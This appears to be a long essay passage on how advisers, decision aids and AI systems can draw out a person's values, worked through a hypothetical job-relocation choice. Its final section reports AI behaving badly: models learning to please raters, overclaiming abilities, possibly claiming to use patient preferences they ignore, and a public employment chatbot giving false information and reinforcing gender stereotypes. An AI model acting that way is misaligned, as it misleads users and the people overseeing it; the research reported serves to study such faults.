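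Adding points like this assumes that the value Ana gets from one thing does not depend on how much she has of another, which may be false. If absorbing work makes her better company at dinner, her evenings are worth more when her work is interesting. Gregory and colleagues advise analysts to check often for this kind of dependence, because it can mean that an objective is missing. Ana may need to add "have some energy left when I get home".

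If the firm refuses, Ana is back to two options and a score of 0.52 for moving. She should compare this with her own judgement before she acts on it. She may feel disappointed when she sees the score, which would be a reason to look for something missing from the calculation, though not proof that it is wrong. So the adviser tells her that most people miss about half of what matters to them, and asks her to double her list. She adds a swimming pool, which both cities have, and larger savings, which she has already counted under pay. She also adds being able to reach her ageing father quickly.

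She gives this 40 points in favour of staying. Moving still has 110 points, but the total is now 250, so its score falls to 0.44.

### When the difference shrinks

Then Ana finds out that the other city is more expensive. After rent and train fares, she would be only 10,000 a year better off. The 60 points were for a difference of 30,000. If each extra thousand is worth the same to her, a difference of 10,000 should get a third as many points, or 20.

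| Difference between the options | Favours | First list | With her father | With the smaller pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings with her partner | staying | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pay | moving | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Interest of the work | moving | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Being near her father | staying | – | 40 | 40 |
| **Score for moving** | | 110/210 = 0.52 | 110/250 = 0.44 | 70/210 = 0.33 |

Someone who still gave pay 60 points because it matters to her as much as ever would be making a mistake called *range neglect*. She would be treating the points as a measure of how much she cares about money in general, when they measure how much she cares about a particular amount. On Ana's first list, this mistake would have changed the result. With 20 points for pay, moving would have scored 70 out of 170, or 0.41. With 60, it would have scored 0.52, and the calculation would have favoured moving because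 of money she wasn't going to get.

The first 10,000 may be worth more to her than the next 20,000, for instance if she would pay off a debt with it. She might then reasonably give it 30 points. But she should depart from 20 only for a reason like this, not because she forgot that the figure had changed.

Gregory and colleagues say that an analyst should set the range of each measure at the start, make it wide enough for every reasonably possible outcome, and not change it afterward. If Ana had set the range for pay at 0 to 30,000 and kept it there, pay would have kept its 60 points after the news about rent. Moving would have scored a third on that range instead of 1, so it would still have received 20 points for pay.

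### Whether the prompt found a value or planted one

Ana's first list left out her father, and adding him changed the result from narrowly favoring moving to favoring staying. If the adviser's prompt only reminded her of something she already cared about, it helped her. But she might instead have taken on a new concern because the adviser asked her for one.

To check this, the researchers in the internship study added an objective to the ones the students rated, "allows me to mentor other employees", which was not on the prepared list and which nobody had mentioned. The students gave it an average of 2.9 out of 9, far below the 6.8 they gave to objectives they had missed and later ticked, so they were evidently not rating everything they were shown highly. But they had picked out the missed objectives themselves, which they had not done with the extra one. A student could read an objective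 for the first time, find it attractive, tick it and rate it highly, so the check can't show that the objective mattered to her before she read it.

Bond and colleagues also found that business students ticked similar numbers of objectives on the prepared list, about 18 on average, whether they had started with headings, examples or no help. The type of help therefore seems not to have changed how many objectives they considered relevant. But they all read the same list, which could have influenced them equally.

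The students who added objectives for an internship also rated the additions about as highly as their first ideas, at 7.23 and 7.28. But most of them had just read that the objectives people leave out are as important as the ones they list, which may have influenced their ratings. Among the students who had not read this message and were only asked to review their lists, only six added anything. They rated their additions even higher than their first ideas, but six people are too few to rule out that the message influenced the other students' ratings.

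Ana's adviser has better evidence, because he knows how the subject came up and can ask about her past. He asked only for more objectives, and she brought up her father herself. If he had asked "and what about your father?", she might have answered as she thinks a good daughter should. She had also noticed the unopened post at her parents' house and worried about it before he asked her anything, so it is hard to believe that his prompt created the concern. If she could remember no earlier sign of this concern, he should wait a week and see whether she mentions her father again.

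Ana may have cared about her father all her life without ever comparing a quick journey to his house with a larger salary. The prompt probably helped her find a value she already had, but she probably worked out its weight of 40 points on the spot. The exact weight hardly matters in this case. With the larger pay gap, staying is ahead if she gives her father anything above 10 points, and with the smaller one, it is ahead even if she gives him none.

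### Whether a well-made answer is enough

Gregory and colleagues would not be troubled to learn that Ana made up the 40 points. Since they think people construct such figures when asked, they don't expect an analyst to test an answer by comparing it with a true one. He can only ask whether he and the person built it well, which in their work on environmental damage means that the method meets five conditions. It should:

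1. take account of the many ways in which something can matter;
2. give people few reasons to refuse to answer;
3. leave out whatever is irrelevant;
4. separate facts from values;
5. ask the right question.

Most of these carry over to Ana. She has to say how much an extra 10,000 a year matters to her, but someone who knows the city can tell her the rents. The condition about irrelevant considerations helps with her doubt about prestige. Gregory and colleagues suggest an analyst can list a doubtful consideration separately and calculate the result with and without it. With the smaller pay gap, moving has 70 points and staying has 140. Even if Ana gave prestige 60 points, moving would reach only 130, so she can decide without settling whether she ought to care about impressing people she knew at university.

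They also want analysts to check people's answers against one another. If someone says one change is twice as good as a second, and the second is four times as good as a third, the analyst should ask whether she really thinks the first is eight times as good as the third. Ana's adviser can check her points in a similar way. If 30,000 a year is worth 60 points and her evenings are worth 100, it would take 50,000 a year to make up for losing the evenings. But when he asked her directly, she said 10,000 one day and 30,000 another.

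The weights of the men with prostate cancer also varied with the method. Gregory and colleagues describe research in which people considered cleaner air and improvements in consumer goods, such as a better camera or video recorder. People said they would pay more for the better goods when they priced each improvement separately, but they preferred cleaner air when they had to choose between the two. Another study found that people gave more weight to a minor feature when they had full information about it for every option but were missing information about other features. Salary is the only part of Ana's choice with exact figures for both cities, so she may give it more weight than she otherwise would.

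An adviser who gets different answers from different methods might decide to trust Ana's overall impression. Many economists prefer overall judgements to sums of parts. Gregory and colleagues prefer the sum, because people who judge a complicated thing as a whole tend to simplify it without noticing and use fewer considerations than they say they do. That is a good reason to make the list, but the example of the women who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster is a reason not to always trust the total.

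The constructive reply is most convincing for the problem it was designed for. A court has to put some figure on the damage to a lake, and if no true figure exists, it can reasonably accept one that people reached by a careful and open procedure. But Ana has to live with her answer, and two careful procedures could lead her to different cities. She couldn't use the five conditions to choose between them. If several methods favor the same option, she has less need to know which one weighs things correctly.

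Sensitivity analysis is useful here because the analyst can vary the weights to see which ones change the result. With the smaller pay gap, and with 50 points for interest and 40 for her father, moving comes out ahead only if about 11,000 a year or less would make up for the lost evenings. Moving scores 0.37 at 30,000 and 0.52 at 10,000, the two prices Ana gave. Her adviser can therefore stop asking about her father and the swimming pool. He can describe a year in which she has 11,000 more to spend but no weekday evenings with her partner, and ask whether she would take it if her work were no more interesting than it is now.

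## Drawing values out in conversation

When the adviser asks Ana whether she would give up her weekday evenings for 11,000 a year, she may say, "I suppose I would, but I'd feel I was letting someone down." He can't put that in a table, but he may learn more about what she values from it than from her points. Counsellors, doctors and teachers have developed ways to get people to say more at moments like this.

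### Listening with a direction

Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling associated with the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, began in addiction treatment. It assumes that people who drink too much or never exercise are usually ambivalent rather than unmotivated. According to *Behavior change*, an article on theories of how people change their habits, some of these people's reasons against changing come from their values or self-image. If a counsellor overlooks this and just gives good advice, clients may see the advice as an attack on their freedom to choose and ignore it. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, which describes a trial of training counsellors in the method, adds that when ambivalent people lean towards one option, the other suddenly looks better.

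The counsellor's main tool is reflective listening. He says back what he thinks the client means, as a statement rather than a question. If Ana says she would feel she was letting someone down, he might say, "You're afraid your partner would feel abandoned." She may reply that she was thinking of her father. His guess was wrong, but it helped her be more specific.

The counsellor also chooses which remarks to follow up. He asks a drinker why he might want to cut down, and when the drinker mentions his children, the counsellor asks to hear more about them. If the drinker says that all his friends drink, the counsellor acknowledges this respectfully but doesn't ask him to elaborate. In *Effectiveness and feasibility of a motivational interviewing intake (MII) intervention*, a plan for a trial in addiction clinics, interviewers are to draw out and reinforce what clients say in favour of change,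 so that clients say such things more often and more strongly as the session goes on.

This makes the method directional. *Motivational Interviewing*, an article on supporting people's autonomy in health counselling, contrasts it with the therapy of Carl Rogers. Rogers also listened closely and without judging, but he did not steer his clients towards a goal. A motivational interviewer has a definite outcome in mind, such as getting the client to stop smoking or take her medication.

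A smoker who comes to a clinic for help with quitting has little reason to object, because the reasons he gives are his own and the counsellor is helping him act on them. But Ana has not asked for help with either moving or staying. Suppose she says, "The work would be wonderful, but I'd hate to miss our evenings." Her adviser could accurately reflect either half. If he asks about the work every time, within an hour she will have made a strong case for moving, entirely in her own words. She may then come to believe it, as some people seem to have done after defending political answers they had never given.

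### Giving both sides equal time

The obvious remedy is to ask about both sides equally. Counsellors call this a decisional balance, after the work of Irving Janis and Leon Mann, and usually do it by listing pros and cons. Miller and Rose (2015) reviewed the research in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* and concluded that going through the pros and cons with ambivalent people tends to make them less committed to changing, though it may strengthen the commitment of people who have already decided to change. They therefore advise counsellors to avoid it when they want to encourage change and to use it when they want to stay neutral.

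*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes two relevant trials with American college students. In one, 131 students with alcohol-related problems either discussed the pros and cons of drinking less for half an hour, wrote them down, or only answered the researchers' questions about their drinking. The three groups drank about the same amount two weeks and six months later. In the other trial, a short motivational interview improved every measure of drinking after one month, compared with an assessment alone, but a longer version that included a decisional balance (weighing the pros and cons of change) did not.

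Something similar may have happened in trials that used motivational interviewing to encourage bowel cancer screening. *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a review of these trials, found mixed results and suggests that exploring people's ambivalence may have reinforced their reluctance to be screened. It points to two studies in which interviewers spent more of the time exploring ambivalence.

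A decisional balance, which treats both sides equally, seems right for Ana because nobody has established that she ought to move. But if listing pros and cons makes undecided people less likely to change, it could favour staying, because that is her current situation. Most of this evidence is about drinking and similar habits, which involve cravings that living in a flat does not, so the effect on Ana may be weaker or absent. Her adviser can check for it by asking her to imagine that she moved a year ago and that her old employer now wants her back. If she would turn down the offer, she may have been favouring whichever city she was in.

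A list also favours reasons that are easy to put into words, as seems to have happened with the women who chose posters. It is better at showing Ana what she has to say on each side than which side matters more.

### Exercises for patients

Two treatments may differ in ways that matter more to some patients than to others, so doctors often need a method that doesn't favour either option. Many use decision aids, which *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* defines as tools that help people choose deliberately by making the decision explicit and telling them, at a minimum, about the options and their outcomes. An aid may be a leaflet, a video or a website, and some include a values clarification exercise.

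*Clarifying Values*, a review by Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), describes what these exercises ask people to do. The simplest ask a patient to mark which advantages and disadvantages matter to her, rate each on a scale, or rank them. Others ask her to divide a fixed number of points among them. In a discrete-choice exercise, she chooses repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differ in several ways, and a researcher infers from her choices what matters most to her. In a time trade-off, she says how many years of life she would give up to avoid living in a particular state of health. In social matching, she watches several characters make the decision and says which one she identifies with. In some aids, the patient just talks with a nurse or counsellor.

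The largest review of decision aids, by Stacey and colleagues (2024) for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. *The Meaning of Screening*, an article about an educational game for prenatal screening, summarises the results. People who used a decision aid scored 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge about their options, and were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also more likely to choose in line with their values if the aid included a part that helped clarify those values. The reviewers found no evidence that decision aids made people more anxious or led them to regret their decisions.

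Much of this benefit could come from the information alone, so Witteman and colleagues looked for randomised trials that tested the exercises separately from the rest of the aid. They found trials of 43 exercises. Combining the results of 11 studies, they found that the exercises reduced the share of people who chose against their stated values by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2 to 6. The exercises also reduced "decisional conflict", a questionnaire measure of how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a decision, by a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect.

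So if a hundred patients did one of these exercises, about four who would otherwise have chosen against their stated values would choose in line with them. That benefit justifies an exercise that takes a few minutes, if the measure is sound.

### How researchers score a match

To decide whether a choice matches a patient's values, researchers typically ask her to rate what matters to her, work out which option fits her ratings best, and check whether she chose it. Suppose a woman with colon cancer can choose between an operation that cures slightly more people and one that causes fewer lasting complications. She rates avoiding complications 9 out of 10 and a better chance of a cure 7. If she then chooses the operation that cures more people, researchers might record that she chose against her values.

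She may have had good reasons. Perhaps she rated complications as important in general, but changed her mind when she saw how small the difference was, much as Ana gave fewer points to pay when the gap shrank. The questionnaire may have left out something important to her, such as which hospital is near her daughter. Or she may have filled it in quickly and thought harder about the operation. In any of these cases, her choice would be a better guide to her values than her ratings. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to measure what matters to people, and even about whether it can be measured. They also say that nobody yet knows whether measuring it affects the decision.

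The score may also favour some exercises over others. The best results came from multicriteria decision analysis, which shows a patient how well each option fits her ratings, roughly as Ana's adviser did with her points. Witteman and colleagues warn that it may have done best because the exercise resembles the test. A patient who has just seen which option fits her ratings can match them by choosing that option, whether or not the ratings were accurate.

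Different exercises seem to give people different priorities, which is some reason to doubt the ratings. In a trial about prostate cancer screening, men who did a discrete-choice exercise became slightly less likely to name the chance of dying as the most important consideration, while men who did a rating and ranking exercise gave it more importance. Neither exercise changed how many intended to be screened. Slovic would expect the difference in priorities if the men were working them out as they answered.

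Patients can also choose in line with their values without feeling any clearer about them. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid …* (2024), Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues tested an exercise that adapts its questions to a patient's earlier answers. The exercise improved the match between patients' values and choices, but did not make them feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. If Ana tells her adviser that she feels much clearer after their talk, he should be pleased, but he shouldn't treat it as proof that she knows what she wants.

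Witteman and colleagues add that their main results rely heavily on studies of fairly similar people making imaginary decisions. They found no difference between real and imaginary decisions, but still want more studies of real ones.

They also found that trials of open discussion did not show strong results, which is surprising if an unhurried talk is the best way to learn what someone cares about. They suggest such conversations may be hard to achieve in practice. In one trial of 99 people with advanced cancers of the digestive system, those who talked about what mattered to them communicated better about their future care, but felt no less conflicted and became more distressed.

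Another trial had better results. It offered 894 women with heavy periods either information about treatments, information and an interview about their preferences, or usual care. Information alone didn't change which treatments the women had. Among those who were also offered the interview, fewer had the more invasive treatment, more were satisfied, and care cost less overall. Their satisfaction suggests that the interview helped them choose what they wanted, though an interviewer who gently favoured the milder treatments might have produced the same result.

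### Values clarification in schools

American teachers were using the phrase "values clarification" well before it was common in medicine. In *Values and Teaching* (1966), Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon argued that children faced so many conflicting messages about how to live that telling them what to value no longer helped. They wanted teachers to help children work out their own values instead. They also set a high standard for what counted as a value. A child had to choose it freely, from alternatives, after considering the consequences. She also had to cherish it, be willing to affirm it publicly, and act on it repeatedly.

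A teacher was supposed to ask questions such as "Did you consider anything else?" and "Is that something you're proud of?", and not to moralise. A popular handbook of exercises followed in 1972, and by the mid-1970s many American schools were using the exercises. Children ranked options, voted on controversial questions, or showed where they stood on a line between two opposite positions.

The claim to neutrality soon proved hard to sustain. In one conversation in *Values and Teaching*, a pupil asks if the class may decide for themselves whether to be honest in tests. The teacher replies that they may decide what they value, but that he values honesty and will insist on it in his classroom. His reply is sensible but not neutral. Howard Kirschenbaum, a co-author of the handbook, later accepted that the method was not value-free. Anyone who encourages children to choose freely and think about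 consequences is already promoting freedom and rational thought.

The exercises could also push children towards particular answers. The critic John Stewart complained that the ends of the line were often so extreme that almost any child would stand near the middle, especially with classmates watching. Children were allowed to pass, but the others would notice if they did. Ana's adviser could make the same mistake in private by asking whether she lives for her work or for other people. She would probably say "somewhere in between", and he would learn very little about her.

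Alan Lockwood reviewed the research in 1978 and found that many of the studies had weak designs and did not support claims that the method improved children's self-esteem or personal adjustment, or changed their values. James Leming reviewed more studies in the 1980s and found that most had failed to produce the predicted changes. Some children may still have become clearer about what they already valued, which a test for changed values would not measure. But supporters had promised more than clarity, and they had no good way to measure clarity.

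### Reasoning about someone else's problem

All these practices involve another person or an exercise that someone else designed. Ana knows far more about her life than anyone else does, so she might wonder what another person could add to her thinking. One possible answer is that people think better about other people's problems than about their own.

In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested this idea, which they named after the biblical king who gave others wise advice but ran his own life badly. In their first experiment, 104 students in romantic relationships imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had admitted to cheating. After thinking about how the relationship would develop, the students said how important it was to know more about the circumstances and to look for a compromise, and how far they had considered other people's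 perspectives. The researchers also counted how many possible outcomes each student listed. Students who thought about a friend's relationship scored about one standard deviation higher on the combined measure than those who thought about their own, a large difference.

The second experiment, with 120 students, used the same story but told some of them to refer to themselves by name and as "he" or "she", asking "Why is she feeling this way?" instead of "Why am I feeling this way?" Students who did this when thinking about their own relationship reasoned about as wisely as those who thought about a friend's. A third experiment, with 469 adults and a different story of betrayal, had similar results, although a small gap may have remained. People aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely than people aged 20 to 40.

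If distance is all an adviser contributes, Ana could get it without one by writing a page in the third person about why she wants the job and what she is afraid of.

But the experiments don't show whether the people who scored higher would have decided better. Swartwood's objection to measures of wisdom applies here too, since someone whose partner has betrayed her may have good reason not to want a compromise. Recommending patience to a friend is also easier than being patient oneself, and part of the gap may reflect how little the imagined problem would affect the person thinking about it. If Ana wrote about herself from a distance, she would probably consider her partner's side more fairly, but she might also give too little weight to how much she wants the job.

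An adviser who thinks about Ana's problem from outside must still avoid mistaking his own preferences for hers. *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* reports two experiments in which long-term couples and young adults who hardly knew each other could both estimate what others want, to some extent independently of their own tastes. Among the young adults, those who felt more concern for others were better at setting their own perspective aside. Familiarity made estimates more accurate for questions about lifestyle but not health. Ana's partner may therefore know better than her adviser whether she would enjoy living by the sea, but the adviser can be of some use without being a close friend.

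### Asking someone who has tried it

Another person may also have already done what Ana is considering. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked students to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date or another student's evaluation of them. Students who knew only how another student had reacted to the event predicted more accurately than those who had information about the event. The experiments were small, with 25 people in the first and 88 in the second.

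Both the participants and independent judges had expected information about the event to be more useful. Time reported that people still preferred to rely on their own predictions after seeing how poor they were. In National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, Gilbert says people find it hard to believe that a neighbour's experience could be a better guide to their future feelings than their own best guess.

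If this applies to jobs, Ana should spend less time picturing the new office and more time asking people who work there how happy they are. Someone who moved to the city from a similar life could tell her how lonely the first winter was. This supports Harman's reply to Paul that people can learn from others whether an unfamiliar life would suit them. But Gilbert's students reacted to events that lasted minutes, and they relied on people much like themselves. Ana would have to find someone like her in the ways that matter, and she might not know which ways those are.

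People's own forecasts are also better than these results may suggest. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports four studies of how people use forecasts of their feelings in decisions about careers, education, politics and health. People relied mostly on how intense they expected their feelings to be, which they predicted better than how often they would have the feelings or how long these would last. One study followed medical students waiting to learn which hospital training programme they would join. Those who more accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the result were more satisfied with their programme months later. The study doesn't show that good forecasting caused the satisfaction, but joining a training programme is much closer to Ana's decision than a speed date is. She can reasonably trust her sense that she would be thrilled to get the job, and ask somebody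 who has taken a similar job how long that feeling lasted.

Ana can also use a stranger's report only to predict how much she will enjoy something. She may learn from ten people that she would soon stop missing her weekday evenings, and still think she ought to spend them with her partner. Their reports can correct her expectations about how she will feel, but they don't settle how much those evenings matter to her.

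### When the adviser hands the decision back

After all this, Ana may ask, "What would you do?" If her adviser wants the answer to be hers, he may be tempted to say that only she can decide.

Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020), in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, found that people don't much like this reply. They ran six experiments with 3,867 people in total. In the first, 196 people imagined choosing between two medical procedures with different risks. The doctor recommended one procedure to some of them and told the others that the choice was theirs. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more helpful (4.58 against 4.04), more competent (5.08 against 4.68) and no less ethical. The researchers call the recommendation "paternalism", but the patient remained free to ignore it, unlike a patient of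 the Emanuels' paternalistic doctor.

In another experiment, people read about both kinds of doctor side by side, and 67.5% chose the one who gave a recommendation. But when Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 doctors which approach patients would prefer, their answers were about evenly split. A much smaller group of financial advisers mostly expected clients to prefer a recommendation.

Advisers can do a good deal to help people decide without recommending an option. In the fifth experiment, some advisers handed the choice back but also described similar cases and what past clients had chosen, and helped the person reach their own decision. People rated these advisers as much more helpful than advisers who only handed the choice back (5.25 compared with 4.31). Advisers who gave the same extra help and a recommendation were rated slightly higher, at 5.63.

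In the last experiment, which used a real choice between two raffles, only people who found the choice difficult favoured an expert who made a recommendation. When the choice was easy, the preference weakened and sometimes reversed. Some people also tell interviewers that they want to decide for themselves. In the interviews for *Cultural Differences in Patients’ Preferences for Paternalism*, 12 of the White American respondents (60%) preferred autonomy. But most of those who explained what they meant by autonomy mentioned working with their doctor, which is different from being left to choose alone.

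These experiments measured what people thought of the adviser, not whether they chose well. The fifth experiment gives advisers reason to be cautious about making recommendations. About 92% of the people who received one said they would follow it, although the adviser had explained that each option had its own risks and benefits. Some would have chosen that option anyway, but it is unlikely that nearly all would have. Ana might well be grateful for a recommendation, follow it, and learn nothing about what she values.

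If her adviser does answer her question, he can try to do so without pressing her. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* suggests how a doctor might do this with a smoker. The doctor says plainly that she thinks he should try to quit, acknowledges that smoking helps him at times and that stopping is hard, and tells him the choice is entirely his and she will respect it. The article warns that this is tricky, because patients easily hear an authority's advice as an order.

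Ana's adviser can also choose when to share his opinion. He could ask her to write down which way she is leaning and why, and only then tell her what he would do. If she changes her mind, they can look at what she wrote and ask whether he gave her a reason she hadn't thought of or whether she just took his word for it.

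## What AI advisers can learn about a person's values

Ana could also talk the job over with an AI system. It would be available late at night, and if it kept her earlier messages, it would have more of her own words to work from than most counsellors do. Several researchers have proposed ways to make such systems wise, and others have tested how well the systems can find out what a person cares about.

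### Wise strategies instead of the right values

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as the ability to deal with intractable problems, which people can't solve by calculation. A problem may be intractable because it involves values a person can't compare, because the outcome may change what she wants, or because nobody can list everything that might happen. Ana's choice is intractable for all three reasons.

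On this account, wise people rely partly on rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and on stories about how a situation arose and where it may lead. But rules of thumb often conflict. For example, a doctor needs to trust her own judgement and also to defer to people who know more. Wise people therefore also use what Johnson and colleagues call metacognitive strategies to manage these simpler ones. They check whether they have the facts a rule requires, choose between rules that conflict, and stop following a rule when it leads to an absurd result. In one of the paper's examples, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better.

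Johnson and colleagues think AI researchers have worked much harder on the simpler strategies than on metacognition. When they wrote, language models were often overconfident and sometimes claimed abilities they lacked, such as access to live information. Johnson and colleagues argue that better metacognition would make AI systems more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating, and safer.

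It also offers this as an alternative to aligning AI with particular human values. People and cultures disagree about values. Even if everyone agreed, they could all be wrong, as earlier generations were about norms that now seem abhorrent. A system built to follow today's values might then hold back moral progress. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it may be easier and more sensible to give AI systems the right strategies for reasoning. For example, if a system can't tell whether an action would be harmful according to one of several conflicting norms, it should by default not take that action.

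This is close to the means view, which is more attractive for an AI system than for a friend. A friend who thinks careers are overrated will influence a few people, but a widely used system with the same opinion could influence millions.

### What the strategies take for granted

Johnson and colleagues' own examples suggest that a wise adviser needs some values. Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money, persuades them to compromise for the sake of their relationship as siblings. The researchers suggest she may have used the rule "Prioritize family relationships", which includes a judgment about how much family matters compared with money. An AI adviser that applied this rule to Ana would probably tell her to stay.

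Johnson and colleagues could answer that a wise person uses metacognition to judge when to set the rule aside. They say Willa would probably not recommend a compromise if she found that one of her children was taking advantage of another. But she would make that exception only because she thinks exploitation is worse than a quarrel. The default of not acting when in doubt also depends on some idea of harm, and it favours whatever happens if nobody acts. An adviser who applied it to Ana's decision would favour her present city.

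A more modest version of the proposal would give an AI adviser a few assumptions that nearly everyone shares, such as that exploitation is bad, and leave everything else to the user. That seems reasonable, and it resembles Tiberius's advice to start from values such as health and friendship. But the shared assumptions don't determine how much weight Ana should give to her partner's wishes. If the designers don't want the system to decide that, Ana has to. So even with good strategies, the system still has to learn each user's values from that user, which it may do well or badly.

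The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, includes values in its definition of wise AI. It wants a system that notices what is morally important in a situation, revises its own policies as it learns, and broadly agrees with people about what is good. The definition also allows for more sophisticated values that people cannot yet recognise. In this respect it resembles the knowledge view and raises the same question of how anyone could tell whether the system was right.

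### Checking whether advice is wise

Chris Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four ways to build an adviser. Developers could reward a model for answers that people rate as wise, or try to work out the principles of wisdom and train a model on those. They could have a model pick relevant sayings from a fixed collection. Or they could train separate models to imitate particular people they consider wise, so that a user could consult several. Leong prefers imitation, though he calls his assessments "hot-takes".

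His main worry about rewarding wise-sounding answers is that wisdom is extremely hard to evaluate. People disagree about what it is, and it may take many situations and years to show whether advice was good. Raters can also bring in assumptions without noticing. Meanwhile, a model can learn to please its raters, and the wording of a question about how to live often reveals what the person asking wants to hear. If Ana asks whether it would be selfish to drag her partner to another city, she has strongly hinted at the answer she wants.

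Imitation avoids part of this problem. Developers can ask a living person whether she would ever say what the model says, and for a dead author they can hold back some of the writing and see how well the model predicts it. These tests show how closely the model resembles the person, but not whether the person is wise, so somebody still has to choose whom to imitate. Leong replies that the other methods involve similar but less visible choices, and that users will be less trusting if their advisers openly disagree. He also warns against combining advice from people with very different aims. Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but a mixture of their advice could be foolish. Even if Ana could question perfect imitations of her devout aunt and her old teacher for as long as she liked, the two would still disagree.

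Wise people also sometimes judge well without being able to say why. If an AI adviser did the same, Ana could not check its advice by reading its reasons. The Meaning Alignment Institute wants its systems to explain their values in terms people can follow, and it suspects that moral reasoning is easier to check than to produce. But it considers it an open question whether people could keep checking the values of a system much wiser than they are.

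Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI systems new versions of the social conflicts that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning, and having people score the systems' reasoning as well as their answers. They acknowledge that no test can replace real-world experience with the system. Swartwood's objection to measures of wise reasoning also applies here.

Ana can check an AI adviser's claim to know her values more easily than she can check its wisdom. She can ask it to predict what she would say about a case they haven't discussed.

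### Questions written by a language model

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used a test of this kind. People who want a computer to act on their preferences usually have to describe them or label many examples. Both are hard because people don't foresee unusual cases. The researchers instead had the language model GPT-4 invent examples for the person to judge, ask yes-or-no questions, or ask open questions.

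The study's 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what should count as a valid email address. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples. The participant and the model then judged new cases separately, and the researchers recorded how much probability the model had given to the participant's answers. GPT-4's questions often drew out more useful information than people's own descriptions or labels. People also said the questions took less effort to answer and raised things they hadn't thought of.

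GPT-4 is now an old model, but the test is still good because the model had to predict answers it had not seen. It shows that a few minutes of questions can reveal something about a person's views, though she may not have held those views beforehand. The participants judged the new cases after the conversation, so a question that changed someone's mind about stealing bread could also have made her later answers easier to predict.

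All three kinds of question could help Ana. An AI adviser might ask what she would miss most, or whether she would still want the job if nobody from university ever heard about it. It could also invent offers, such as the same job on a two-year contract while her partner keeps the flat. A human adviser might think of three or four such cases in an hour, but a language model can produce dozens and adjust each one to her last answer. It would need to vary them widely, because a run of similar examples might narrow what she thinks about, as happened when students saw sample objectives for choosing a business school.

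### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted an interview to bring out the values behind people's judgements, whereas GPT-4's questions were meant to predict the judgements themselves. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. If someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, "quiet enough for an intimate talk" is such a criterion, but "open tonight" isn't.

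Their procedure has five steps:

1. A participant reads a question that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a request for advice about an abortion.
2. A language model interviews the participant about what a good answer should pay attention to.
3. The participant's answers become a "values card", which describes what she would look for in that situation.
4. Participants compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for the situation.
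5. The researchers combine these judgements into a *moral graph*, in which each link leads from one card to another that people considered wiser in the same situation.

The cards are much more specific than the words people usually give when asked for their values. A survey might record "freedom", while a card might contain a criterion such as whether the answer helps the person find actions that affirm her autonomy. The interview therefore does part of what the specification view says wisdom does. If Ana began with "partnership", the interview might lead her to "we each know what the other's day was like", which she could use to compare living arrangements.

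Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. They found that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Participants also said the process gave them a better idea of what mattered to them. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not decided in advance who counted as an expert.

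These are good results for a procedure meant to give AI developers a target the public will accept, but they are weaker evidence that the cards described values people already had. A person can sincerely endorse a well-written card for the same reason that people in the choice-blindness experiments endorsed opinions they had never given. And even if most people rank "we know what the other's day was like" above "we are never apart", Ana might be an exception.

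### Using what the adviser has learned

An adviser could learn Ana's values correctly and then ignore them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a way to test for this with newer models. The researchers gave medical cases to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 in 13 versions. One version stated no preference, and the other 12 each added a sentence about what the patient wanted, covering both sides of six issues, such as whether she cared more about the length of her life or its quality. Each model had to recommend a treatment, rate from 1 to 5 how aggressive the recommendation was, and report whether the patient's values had influenced it. Researchers can then check the reports by comparing the recommendations made with and without each preference. A model might claim to have taken a preference into account but give the same advice without it.

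Ana could try a rough version at home. She could tell the system in one conversation that her evenings matter more to her than money, then say the reverse in a new one. If the advice stays the same, the system isn't using what she tells it. If the advice reverses, the system may be using her values, or it may just be repeating what she said as a recommendation. She could learn more by describing her situation without ranking anything and asking the system what it thinks she values, and why.

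AI career advisers have also made more basic mistakes. Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, studied a chatbot built on ChatGPT that a European public employment service launched in early 2024. From 16,908 logged conversations, they closely analysed 187 that raised ethical problems. These contained 593 sensitive replies, in which they found 32 ways of violating nine core values, including truthfulness. The chatbot gave some users false information. Its career suggestions were varied enough to seem to meet the rules against discrimination, but they still subtly reinforced gender stereotypes.

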